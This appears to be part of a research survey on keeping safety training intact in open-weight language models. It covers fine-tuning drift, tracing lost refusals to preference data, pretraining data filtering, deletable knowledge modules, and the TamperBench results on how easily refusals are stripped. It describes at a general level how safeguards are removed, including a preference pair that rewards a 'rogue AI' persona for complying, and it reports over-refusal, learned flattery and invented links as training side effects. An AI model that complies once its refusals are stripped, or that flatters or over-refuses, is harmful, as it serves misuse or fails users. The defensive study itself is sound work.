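The 3% comes from *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* by Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), who found that a few hundred safety examples, about 3% of the training data, made models in Meta's LLaMA family substantially safer without a significant loss on standard tests of ability. When they added too many, the models began to refuse safe questions that resembled unsafe ones. A sensible mix would therefore include refusals alongside helpful replies to harmless questions that resemble unsafe ones, such as how to kill the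 bacteria in a water tank.

The harder problem is choosing the examples. English refusal examples may do little for a model that serves customers in Thai, and examples written for general chatbots would get in the way of a team building a tool for toxicologists. A library's maintainers would be deciding what thousands of other people's models refuse to discuss, and some developers would object even if the examples were well chosen. Developers would at least need to be able to see the set, replace it and leave it out.

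### Limiting how far the model moves

Another approach is to let the model learn the new task but penalise it for drifting from its starting point. Many forms of preference training already include such a penalty. Let $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ be the starting model's probability of giving response $y$ to prompt $x$, let $\pi$ be the model in training, and let $r(x,y)$ be the reward for that response. Training then maximises

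$$\mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the two models' probabilities differ and $\beta$ sets how much that difference costs. The best solution, as Bhalla and colleagues recall from earlier work, is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose the starting model complies with a harmful request 5% of the time and refuses otherwise, and flawed training data reward complying by one unit more than refusing. The formula multiplies the odds of complying by $e^{1/\beta}$. The trained model then complies 12.5% of the time with $\beta = 1$, 28% with $\beta = 0.5$, and about 74% with $\beta = 0.25$.

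A strong penalty helps, but it holds back wanted changes in the same way. If the coffee-machine firm wants its assistant to mention the two-year guarantee, and the starting model does so 5% of the time, the same reward with $\beta = 1$ would raise that to only 12.5%. A library can't raise $\beta$ for everyone without making fine-tuning less effective.

A more selective penalty may avoid much of this problem. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues found that refusal training works mostly on the first few words of a reply. Once a model has begun with "I can't help with that", it rarely goes on to help. When they penalised changes to those words more heavily than changes to the rest of the reply, the models kept more of their refusals through fine-tuning and still learned the new tasks. This suits a library well because it needs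 no extra data, but it would be less suitable for a developer whose task is to change how replies begin.

### Testing after every run

A library could also leave training unchanged and run the before-and-after test suggested in the previous section. The test would need harmful requests, to catch lost refusals, and innocent requests that look harmful, to catch needless refusals. Public test sets already exist for both. Bhalla and colleagues used HarmBench for the harmful requests and XSTest for the innocent ones.

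If refusals of harmful requests fall from 98% to 93%, the fall would be hard to distinguish from chance in a test with 50 requests, because the difference is only about 1.2 times its standard error. With 300 requests, it is about three times the standard error. The library would then need to generate 600 replies, usually short ones, and use a guard model or simple software to sort them into answers and refusals, which would add little to most training runs.

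But standard tests find only the weaknesses they cover. A plain list of harmful requests would have missed OLMo 2's weakness to requests that include formatting instructions. Repeating each request in a few forms, such as inside a story or with a demand for bullet points, would catch more weaknesses but require proportionately more prompts.

Of these remedies, the test is the easiest to justify as a default. It takes nothing away from developers, doesn't require the library's maintainers to decide what a model should refuse, and lets developers ignore a result they dislike, though that is also its drawback. Mixing in examples or penalising drift would protect people who never read the output, but maintainers would have to be much surer of the side effects before imposing either.

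By default, the main fine-tuning tools include no protection for a model's safety training beyond what is already part of the mathematics of preference training. In the 2025 releases of TRL (Hugging Face's fine-tuning library), Axolotl and Unsloth, three of the most popular tools, a standard supervised run trained only on the developer's examples, with no added safety examples, no penalty for drift from the starting model and no test of refusals at the end. TRL did apply a drift penalty by default in direct preference optimisation (DPO), the most common form of preference training, but as part of the method and not as a safety measure. None of these steps protects against people who remove refusals on purpose, which is what the TamperBench benchmark measures.

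### Tracing lost refusals to the examples that caused them

A developer can learn from a test that refusals have fallen without learning why. Ai2 releases nearly everything it used to build its Olmo models, which allowed Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, to look for the causes of such changes. Bhalla and colleagues, most of them at Goodfire, published the study three months before Ai2 (2026) described it in September. They worked mainly with Dolci, a set of about 260,000 preference pairs used to train Olmo 3.

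Their method examines the data before any preference training. They ran the pairs through a model already trained to follow instructions, and used a sparse autoencoder to break the model's internal activity into many separate features. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognisable concept, such as refusing or religious scripture. Single features are often too narrow to be useful, so the researchers grouped those that tend to be active together.

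For each pair $i$ and feature group $m$, they calculated a score $u_{i,m}$. It is positive if the features appear more in the preferred response and negative if they appear more in the rejected one. They also sorted the pairs into clusters by topic. For a cluster $B_k$ they then compared the average score inside with the average outside:

$$\Delta_{k,m} = \mathbb{E}_{i \in B_k}[u_{i,m}] - \mathbb{E}_{i \notin B_k}[u_{i,m}].$$

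The subtraction matters because preferred responses may generally be longer and so contain more of almost everything. If $\Delta_{k,m}$ is strongly negative for refusals in a cluster of harmful requests, the data reward the model for not refusing them. The researchers kept only results that pointed the same way in both halves of the data.

They then ran the preference training and checked their predictions. Across feature groups, the predicted changes accounted for about 90% of the variation in the actual changes ($R^2 = 0.9$). A second version of the method, which looks for behaviour tied to particular kinds of prompt, was less accurate ($R^2 = 0.58$). Many of its clusters each contain only about 0.1% of the data (some 260 pairs), which may be too little to change the model noticeably.

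Part of the safety loss came from preference pairs with their labels reversed. In one example from Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, the prompt sets up a fictional world without ethics and asks the model, as a rogue AI, to find a drug dealer. The preferred response plays along and the rejected one refuses. The trained model had learned to comply with this kind of framing. It went along with a request about illegally modifying a gun, which it had refused before preference training, because the request claimed to be research for a thriller.

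Bhalla and colleagues compared several ways of preventing this. Removing the offending pairs stops the model from learning the bad lesson but can't add anything to its existing refusals. Reward shaping leaves the pairs in and corrects the reward instead:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, s(x,y),$$

where $s$ measures how strongly a response shows the unwanted behaviour and $\lambda$ sets the size of the correction. It was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests across the four models without also increasing refusals of innocent ones. A larger $\lambda$ gave more refusals, and the models kept much of the general improvement from preference training. Telling the model in the prompt to behave badly during training, so that it would not learn the behaviour as a general habit, gave no consistent benefit.

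The method was less successful with narrower habits. Preference training had also taught the model to flatter people who asked nonsensical physics questions and to invent web links when asked about sensitive subjects. The corrections reduced these habits on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically reliable. A bias toward one genre of fan fiction persisted even after the researchers filtered out the relevant preference pairs, probably because the earlier instruction data contained a larger set of similar examples. A developer who filters only the data from the last stage of training may therefore leave the cause in place.

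Goodfire sells a platform built on these techniques, so it has an interest in showing that they work, although Dolci is public and others can check the result. A library also could not easily apply the full method by default, because the method needs the training data and a sparse autoencoder trained for the particular model. The researchers could compare Olmo before and after each stage, and read the individual pairs, only because Ai2 had published the pairs, the intermediate checkpoints and the training recipes. Few popular models are released with all three.

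By default, a training library could save a list of the examples used in each run, the settings and a few intermediate checkpoints. With these records, the coffee-machine firm could investigate its own fine-tuning, though not what had happened to its base model before the download. If the final test showed a drop in refusals, the firm could find the checkpoint where the drop began and look at the examples the model had been training on at that point.

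## What safeguards can be built into a base model before release?

A safeguard has the widest reach when the maker builds it into the base model, because every quantised copy and fine-tuned version is made from that model's weights. The maker does the work once, and everyone who adapts the model starts from the result, including people who download it from a repackager.

However, the maker of an open-weight model gets only one chance to build in safeguards. After outside testers found that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month. A company can release a closed model's weights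 later but can't take them back once they are out, so the safeguards have to be in the weights on the day of release.

Researchers have tried leaving dangerous material out of the training data, rewriting it so that the model learns better habits from it, and confining what the model learns from it to parts of the model that the developer can delete.

### Absent knowledge and suppressed knowledge

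*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, recounts an argument that safety fine-tuning, including refusal training, often acts as a "wrapper" around abilities that remain in place. Data filtering aims to keep a model from learning harmful abilities at all. As EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* post puts it, a model that doesn't know how to make a bomb is unlikely to help anyone make one, even if it never refuses.

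Unlearning is meant to get the same result later, by training a finished model until it can no longer use certain knowledge. One leading method, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal activity on dangerous topics and is designed to preserve it on everything else. Judged only by its answers to questions, an unlearned model can look at least as ignorant as one that never saw the material.

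Filtering data before training and unlearning it afterward have different effects when someone later fine-tunes the model. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) compared models that had never seen most medical text with one that had unlearned it. The unlearned model started much worse at predicting medical text, but its error fell sharply almost as soon as fine-tuning began, while the filtered models improved gradually. This makes sense if the unlearned model only had to undo the suppression and the filtered models had to learn medicine.

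A safeguard's tamper resistance is the effort needed to undo it by changing the model's weights. Measuring that effort is the best available test of whether knowledge is absent or merely suppressed, but the result is a matter of degree, because any model can learn a missing subject given enough good data.

### How Deep Ignorance filtered its training data

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed public study of data filtering as a safeguard. The researchers wanted models that lacked biological knowledge useful for making weapons. Testing with dangerous facts would have been reckless, so they used WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on related but harmless topics, such as which viral vectors can carry genes into non-dividing cells.

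Their filter had two stages. For the first, they used a Meta language model to extract a list of key terms from 24,453 scientific documents that accompany WMDP-Bio. A document with fewer than two of these terms went straight into the training data. This stage needs only a text search, which takes little computation on ordinary processors, and it cleared 91.58% of the documents in the main training set.

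A paper on making a virus more infectious and a school lesson on washing hands can contain the same keyword. The second stage therefore used ModernBERT-Large, a small language model fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled documents, to estimate how likely each flagged document was to contain the unwanted knowledge. The filter removed documents that scored above a threshold. Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips. The classifier used an estimated 0.83% of the computing needed to train the base model, largely because it processed only about a tenth of the documents, those flagged in the first stage.

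The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). One model saw unfiltered data. For the "strong filter" model, they removed every document the keywords flagged, without using the classifier. The "weak filter" model had the same main training data as the "strong filter" model, but they used both the keywords and the classifier to filter the final 50 billion tokens, a phase with more high-quality and specialised text. The keywords flagged 9.36% of the documents in that phase, and the classifier cleared nearly half of those, so only 4.96% were removed. The researchers replaced the removed documents with cleared ones to keep the amount of science similar.

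The effect was hard to measure because always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, while random guessing would score 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model rates each answer separately, without seeing the alternatives. On this version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, they did worse than the unfiltered model, as intended, but circuit breaking reduced scores further. Filtering caused no apparent overall loss on non-biology tests of common sense, reading comprehension and 53 academic subjects.

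### How much retraining the filtered models withstood

To test tamper resistance, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the documents they had drawn the keywords from. The attack ran for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, whereas earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models remained substantially resistant to the end, and withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best methods applied after training.

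The researchers also fine-tuned the models on harmless Wikipedia articles. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' scores on the biology questions did not change. This result is more relevant to most downstream developers. The coffee-machine firm's support conversations might weaken the model's refusals, as the previous section described, but the model can't learn virology from them.

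The result is less reassuring against a determined attacker. The attack took about 17 hours on two chips and used about one token for every 1,800 in the original training. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this is not much, since anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run thousands. They think good data may be the main obstacle. WMDP's datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and an attacker who wanted truly dangerous material would need experts who know what to include. But nobody has measured how much of that material an attacker would need.

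In the University of Oxford's announcement (2025), Casper said that the model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". That claim is stronger than the experiment supports, and the paper predicts that other attacks would recover more of these capabilities.

### When someone supplies the missing facts

Models increasingly search the web and read what they find, so they can pick up facts that were missing from their training data. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, with help from another language model, and asked each question with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when they could read the abstract, even though they had not learned the facts in training.

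Circuit breaking helped here because it impaired the models' use of biological information even when they were given the answer. Filtering and circuit breaking therefore partly make up for each other's weaknesses. But when the researchers both fine-tuned the models and supplied the abstracts, every defence failed, including the two combined.

One reply from the researchers is that a person with the same search tool could find the information without the model's help. That is convincing for a single fact in an abstract, but less so if the difficult part is combining 50 papers or working out why an experiment failed. A model with strong general reasoning may help with those tasks even if it never studied the subject, and the questions in this test don't measure that help.

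The researchers also tried to improve on filtering by training the models on false biology, using documents that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had rewritten to be wrong. This didn't clearly help, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that even incorrect biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

### Does filtering work in other models?

Anthropic ran its own experiment at about the same time, on information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report that accuracy on harmful questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing would score 25%, the filter removed a third of what the model knew above chance:

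$$\frac{33.7 - 30.8}{33.7 - 25} \approx 0.33.$$

General ability did not fall significantly, but the model had little knowledge of the subject to begin with, and the researchers did not test whether fine-tuning would restore that knowledge.

In a later study of how the effect changes with model size, Rathi and Radford trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. Models this small have no dangerous abilities worth measuring, so they filtered out medical text as a stand-in and tried to keep biology. They also filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, so that a page on farming could stay in the training data without its sentence about salmonella. Their largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the figure was about one thirtieth.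 Both gaps grew as the models got larger.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also removed medical text from the training data, but they found filtering much easier to undo. After fine-tuning on about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, roughly the length of a novel, their filtered model with a billion parameters predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered one. Adding a form of unlearning to the original training raised the amount of text needed to 2.09 million tokens. After every 50 ordinary steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. This also led to a somewhat larger loss on biology questions.

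Different measures probably explain much of why 100,000 tokens were enough in one study when 305 million were not enough in another. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their style and vocabulary, which takes far less training than learning to answer questions correctly. The unfiltered model that the filtered one had to match in the 100,000-token study was also small and trained on educational web pages, so its medical knowledge was limited. Still, the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* apply to one set of models and tests, and a maker can't assume that another filtered model would resist as much training.

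| Study | Largest model (parameters) | What the filter removed | Fine-tuning | Result for filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Biology related to weapons | 305 million tokens | Still substantially resistant on question tests |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Medicine | Until it matched an unfiltered model at predicting medical text | Needed 1.5 times (documents) to 13 times (tokens) as much as an unlearned model |
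| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.0 billion | Medicine | Until it matched an unfiltered model at predicting medical text | Needed 100,000 tokens |

It is also unclear whether filtering becomes harder to undo in larger models. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, undoing filtering alone took 130,000 tokens of fine-tuning for the smallest model and 100,000 for the largest, although the largest had about nine times as much original training. None of these follow-ups tested models as large as those in *Deep Ignorance*, which are far smaller than today's leading open-weight models.

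Evidence from released models is thin and less encouraging. Casper and colleagues cite a test that found filtering ineffective in OpenAI's gpt-oss. The reason is hard to establish because companies that report filtering don't disclose their methods or how much they remove, as EleutherAI complained in 2025. Makers of biological models, which work with DNA or protein sequences instead of text, also rely on filtering. Evo 2's makers left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). But Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports that harmful knowledge may persist in such models and that common techniques can recover it.

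### Why ignorance does not make a model well behaved

A model that knows no virology can still lie, insult people or go along with a fraud, because these habits don't depend on a small body of specialised facts that a filter could remove.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues try to make a base model safe before any separate refusal training by changing its training data. They built SafeLM, a family of models with 1.7 billion parameters, and used a small classifier to score web text for safety. They turned some of the text into refusals of unsafe requests. They rewrote other harmful text with added context to create a dataset called Moral Education. For example, a post that mocks someone for an eating disorder might become a passage that explains the illness and the harm such mockery does. This keeps the subject in the training data but sets a better example for the model.

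Deleting harmful material from training data can backfire, which is one reason to rewrite it instead. O'Brien and colleagues describe two studies, one by Maini's group, in which models trained without toxic or harmful text were sometimes easier to trick after safety training than models that had seen it. Both groups suspected that a model has to understand bad behaviour to avoid it.

That seems to conflict with *Deep Ignorance*, where deletion worked well. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works better on knowledge than on propensities. Facts about virology are precise and come from a small share of documents, so a filter can remove most of them, whereas insults need only ordinary words, nearly all of which also appear in harmless text. This is a hypothesis, but their tests of Maini and colleagues' models fit it. Versions trained on filtered data did not consistently resist harmful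 fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones, and the researchers could still get harmful answers by putting examples of them in the prompt.

Rewriting therefore seems to give downstream developers a better starting point, but there is no good evidence yet that its effects are hard to remove. If further training can easily remove the resulting habits, rewriting has the same weakness as refusal training.

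Filtering can also affect how well later refusal training works. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. The model trained without medical tokens refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in other refusals. It seems to have learned to recognise words it had barely seen. But the filtered models were worse at telling one branch of medicine from another, so a developer could not easily train them to answer questions on one branch and refuse questions on another.

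### Modules that the maker can delete

Filtering a model's training data withholds the removed knowledge from every user, including the vaccine researcher. AE Studio, a software company that also does safety research, worked with Anthropic on a method called GRAM to avoid this. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes training one model on all the data but confining much of what it learns about each sensitive subject to a separate module.

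Language models consist of many layers, and each layer contains a large block of artificial neurons. GRAM adds a few small modules beside that block, one per sensitive subject. If $E_1$ is the ordinary block and $E_2,\dots,E_N$ are the modules, the combined output for an input $h_{\text{in}}$ is

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}}),$$

where $m_i$ is 1 if module $i$ is on and 0 if it is off. The ordinary block is always on.

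When the training text contains virology, the virology module is on and always learns from it. The rest of the model learns from that text only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment). On general text, a randomly chosen module is sometimes on, so that the model learns to work with or without it. After training, the maker can delete the virology module, which removes much of the model's knowledge of virology.

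The researchers measured what remained by comparing each model with an ordinary one trained on everything. Each model's score is the fraction of the ordinary model's training run at which that model had reached the same prediction error on the subject. A score of 1 means nothing was lost, while 0.6 means the model predicts the subject as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through training.

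The first experiment used a 26-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, with four removable topics. Stories about deadlines scored 0.61 with that topic's module off, close to the 0.65 of a model that had never seen them. Both scores are well above zero because stories about deadlines share most of their language with other stories. The second experiment used an 800-million-parameter model and more realistic subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Deleting modules again worked about as well as filtering the training data. It was also about as resistant to fine-tuning on the deleted subject, whereas a model that had unlearned the subject recovered most of its ability.

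A single GRAM run with four modules gives 16 combinations, since each module can be on or off. Filtering would need a separate training run for each combination. The third experiment covered seven model sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and GRAM stayed close to filtering at every size. When the maker removed virology, larger models lost more in relative terms, and fine-tuning restored less of what they had lost. Roland and colleagues note, however, that larger models were still better at the removed subjects than smaller ones in absolute terms.

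These results warrant caution, partly because the researchers ran the two largest model sizes only once each. The 5-billion-parameter model gave an odd result on retained virology, which they attribute to its settings. They measured prediction error on text, not performance on real tasks, and have not tested how refusal training or other later training would affect the separation. A simpler method, which trains a filtered model and then adds each subject back with an adapter, did about as well in the main comparison. GRAM had an advantage when several subjects were turned on at once.

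Public claims about GRAM are stronger than the evidence. In an AE Studio press release (2026), chief executive Judd Rosenblatt said that the removal held "even when simulated attackers tried to train the knowledge back in". Those attackers trained on about half a million tokens, roughly one six-hundredth of the amount in *Deep Ignorance*, and the paper predicts partial recovery with much more data or computing. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* is more restrained. It calls the results preliminary and says the company has not used GRAM in its production models and may never do so.

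When the data are well labelled, GRAM offers little beyond filtering to a developer that only wants to publish weights, because the published model will have, at best, about as little dangerous knowledge as a filtered one. GRAM mainly helps a company that also wants to run the full version for vetted customers, since one training run can produce both versions. That could still matter for open models, because such a company would have less reason to publish the dangerous parts along with the rest.

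### What filters miss and what they remove

Models can learn from small amounts of text that a filter misses. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2 learned some basic French from occasional phrases in the English pages it was trained on. A filter that uses English keywords might also miss a virology paper in Thai. Casper and colleagues list the internet's many languages as an unsolved problem, and add that larger models may need more thorough filtering because they learn more from each example.

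Roland and colleagues tested the effect of missing labels by removing them from half of their data. Filtering then let the unlabelled half of the sensitive material through. On subjects the models were not supposed to learn, the filtered models scored 0.85, compared with 0.60 for GRAM. Once a module has begun to specialise in virology, it apparently absorbs much of what the model learns from unlabelled virology too. This result is probably the best argument for using GRAM in open releases, but the labels were removed at random. Real filters tend to miss the same kinds of document, such as those in a neglected language, and a module may not absorb those as well.

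A filter that does well in tests can also do badly in use. Anthropic's most accurate classifier scored 0.96 out of 1 on test documents written by language models. But when Chen and colleagues added it as a second check on real training data, the resulting model had slightly more knowledge of weapons than one trained on unfiltered data. They think this is probably because real documents differ too much from the artificial ones. Developers may discover such problems only after an expensive training run, which they then have to repeat.

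Stricter filters catch more harmful material but also remove more useful material. In Anthropic's experiment, the main drawback of an aggressive filter was a loss of ordinary chemistry and biology. The strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* dropped more than 8% of all documents, many of which a closer reading would have cleared. A filtered model may also answer questions without detecting the gaps in its knowledge. One of Rathi and Radford's filtered models generated a reply to a user that described dry lips as a possible symptom of cancer or heart disease. A confident wrong answer like this may be worse than a refusal for a developer building a health service on the model.

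O'Brien and colleagues think better classifiers can reduce such mistakes, and results from token filtering support this view. Rathi and Radford's models lost less knowledge of biology with token filtering than with document filtering, for the same loss of medical knowledge. Makers could also list the subjects they removed, so that developers know when to choose a different model. But better classifiers won't help when the same knowledge is both useful and dangerous.

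### The difficulty with cybersecurity

Advanced virology is a fairly good candidate for removal because few people need it. Cybersecurity is a harder case because programmers have to understand how an attacker would use a security hole in order to fix it, and much of the skill needed to find one is reading code carefully. A filter strict enough to prevent attacks could leave a model that is bad at programming. Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering can separate offensive hacking from defence, and Anthropic accepts that some knowledge may be impossible to separate cleanly by any method.

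Cybersecurity was one of GRAM's four subjects, but the training material was research papers, and the researchers measured how well the model predicted more of them. The results show that a module can hold much of what a model learns from security papers, but not that deleting the module would stop the model from attacking a website. That module would also contain both attack and defence.

The developers' answer is to keep the knowledge and control who can use it. A security team could have the module turned on while everyone else has it off. This works only while the developer runs the model itself, since anyone who downloads the module can copy and share it. If the coffee-machine firm wanted to check its online shop for security holes, it might get no help from the open-weight version and have to prove its identity to use the hosted one.

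## How well do the safeguards of released models survive deliberate removal?

Removing the refusal training from an open-weight model now takes little skill, time or money. Researchers have developed defences, but none of those compared in TamperBench, a 2026 benchmark, reliably prevented removal while keeping the model useful. *Deep Ignorance* found that knowledge kept out of a model by filtering its training data is harder to add later.

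### How cheap removal has become

In May 2026, the Financial Times removed the safeguards from a copy of Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, using a free tool and no specialist hardware. The newspaper and Alice, an AI security company, also tested models whose safeguards had been removed. The models responded to prompts about biological weapons, malware and child exploitation, according to *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, the Financial Times article as republished by The Irish Times. Google told the Financial Times that deliberate removal of safeguards is a known problem for all open models.

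Alice's chief executive, Noam Schwartz, said in an NPR report the same month that the work used to need a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory. He said in WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* that anyone with an internet connection and a $400 laptop can now do it. Alice sells protection against such dangers, so it has a reason to stress them, but the journalists' own test supports his point.

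Most counts of models with their safeguards removed rely on labels that people put on their own uploads to Hugging Face. NPR found over 6,000 models stripped by one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024. The AI publication Transformer found more than 6,500 under three common labels in July 2026, as 何 reports in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (2026). ThreatDown's *The guardrails problem just played out on both sides* gives a security company's count of more than 6,000, with 22 million downloads in 30 days. New uploads rose from 75 in July 2025 to a peak of 822 in April 2026.

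Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the tool that the Financial Times used, told the newspaper that people had made more than 3,500 models with it since its release in 2025 and had downloaded those models 13 million times. These figures are his own, and they overlap with the other counts, so adding them together would count many models twice.

Even 6,500 models would be only about 0.3% of the public models on Hugging Face. The labels are also unreliable, because they miss stripped models whose publishers don't advertise the fact and include some that still refuse a little. The publisher of one stripped version of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.AI, claims it refuses 7.5% of harmful requests. The 22 million downloads also don't mean 22 million people. The counts are good evidence that stripped models have become much easier to find, but weak evidence of how much harm people do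 with them.

That harm is hard to measure because people run the models on their own computers, where the makers can't see the prompts. NPR reported only scattered examples. Several people on X said they had used models with the safeguards removed to make pornography. A member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" AI, and a user of a cybercrime forum recommended Weidmann's tool to someone planning scam calls.

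### Why one capable person is enough

Most people who want a model without safeguards don't have to remove them themselves. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) divides potential users into four groups, from ordinary users who don't modify weights to well-resourced actors with skills and computing power comparable to a developer's. Someone in a more capable group can remove the safeguards and republish the model for ordinary users to download and run.

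The work of removing a model's safeguards therefore has to be done only once, like the work of building a shared safeguard. Suppose removal takes a skilled person 10 hours, and 10,000 people download the stripped copy. That is 3.6 seconds of work per user. If a better safeguard made removal take a hundred times as long, it would still be only 6 minutes per user.

In Hirshleifer's terms, removal is close to a best-shot good. Making removal harder protects against the other 9,999 people only if it deters everyone who is both able to do it and willing to publish the result. Makers also have very little time to react. Weidmann said he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

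The largest open-weight models still need expensive hardware after they have been stripped of their safeguards and republished, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse of those models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. The cost of hardware becomes less of a barrier as smaller models become more capable, and when someone publishes a quantised copy of a large one.

### What tamper-resistant training tries to achieve

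Tamper-resistant training aims to make removing a safeguard require an effort closer to retraining the model than to a few minutes of fine-tuning. In one approach, the developer simulates an attack during safety training, checks how far the model's refusals weaken, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would weaken them less. Another approach is circuit breaking. A third, Self-Degraded Defense (SDD), aims to make the model much less capable if an attacker removes its refusals.

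A test of tamper resistance therefore has to measure what the attacker gains and what the attacker loses. Let $\theta$ be the released model's weights and $a(\theta)$ the weights after an attack $a$. If $H$ measures how harmful the model's answers are and $U$ measures its general ability, the tester looks for

$$\max_{a}\; H(a(\theta)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad U(a(\theta)) \ge 0.9\,U(\theta).$$

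The result measures how harmful an attacker can make the model without reducing its ability by more than a tenth. A lower value means better tamper resistance. Without the condition on $U$, an attack would count as successful even if the model agreed to everything but could no longer answer correctly.

The search for the maximum also has to be thorough, because a defence that stops an attack with one set of training settings may fail when the attacker changes them. Researchers have often reported that their own defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, but the best of these defences held for only several hundred steps when other researchers tested them.

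Resisting clever prompts is different from surviving deliberate removal. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, seemed harder to trick with prompts than other Chinese open-weight models it had tested. But CAISI added that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist prompts.

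### How the defences did in TamperBench

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) applies the same attacks and measurements to every model, so defences can be compared for the first time. It tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had trained to resist tampering. It used nine kinds of attack, including ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data, and tried 40 combinations of settings for each attack on each model.

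The harmfulness score $H$ comes from StrongREJECT, which rates answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 by whether the model complies and how specific and convincing the answer is. The ability score $U$ comes from 560 questions in MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 for harmfulness under at least one attack while keeping at least 90% of its ability. The undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored between 0.86 and 0.90.

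The two defences that showed some benefit were CRL, which extends circuit breaking, and TAR, which simulates attacks during training. The table compares the published versions of both with the ordinary chat version of the same 8-billion-parameter model.

| Version of Llama 3 | Highest harmfulness after an attack | MMLU-Pro score before any attack |
|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 0.88 | About 0.45 |
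| CRL | 0.87 | About 0.45 |
| TAR | 0.76 | About 0.18 |

TAR resisted deliberate removal best, but the model lost well over half of its MMLU-Pro score before anyone attacked it. Part of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. Few developers would choose such a model. CRL did almost nothing against deliberate attacks, but it reduced the damage from harmless fine-tuning, with an average harmfulness score of 0.26 compared with 0.35 for the undefended model. CRL would be more useful than TAR for the coffee-machine firm, which isn't trying to remove the safeguards.

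Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to two Llama models and one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD left average harmfulness after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended score on both chat models. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. CTRL and T-Vaccine cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 0.07 and 0.09, and average harmfulness after attacks was still at least 0.70.

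Some defences did much better against a weaker attack that used less training and only a small share of harmful data. With tuned settings, Booster cut harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on the Qwen model, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on one Llama model. Against the full attack, no tuned defence kept harmfulness below 0.82. Such defences might help when a developer's own data happens to contain some harmful examples, but they give little protection against someone who sets out to remove the refusals.

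StrongREJECT rates how convincing an answer is, so a confident but wrong answer to a question about weapons can score highly, and models this small probably give many such answers. The main comparison includes few large models, but in a smaller trial the researchers found that safeguards were about as easy to remove from models with 32 and 70 billion parameters. They did not test data filtering, so their results don't contradict those of *Deep Ignorance*.

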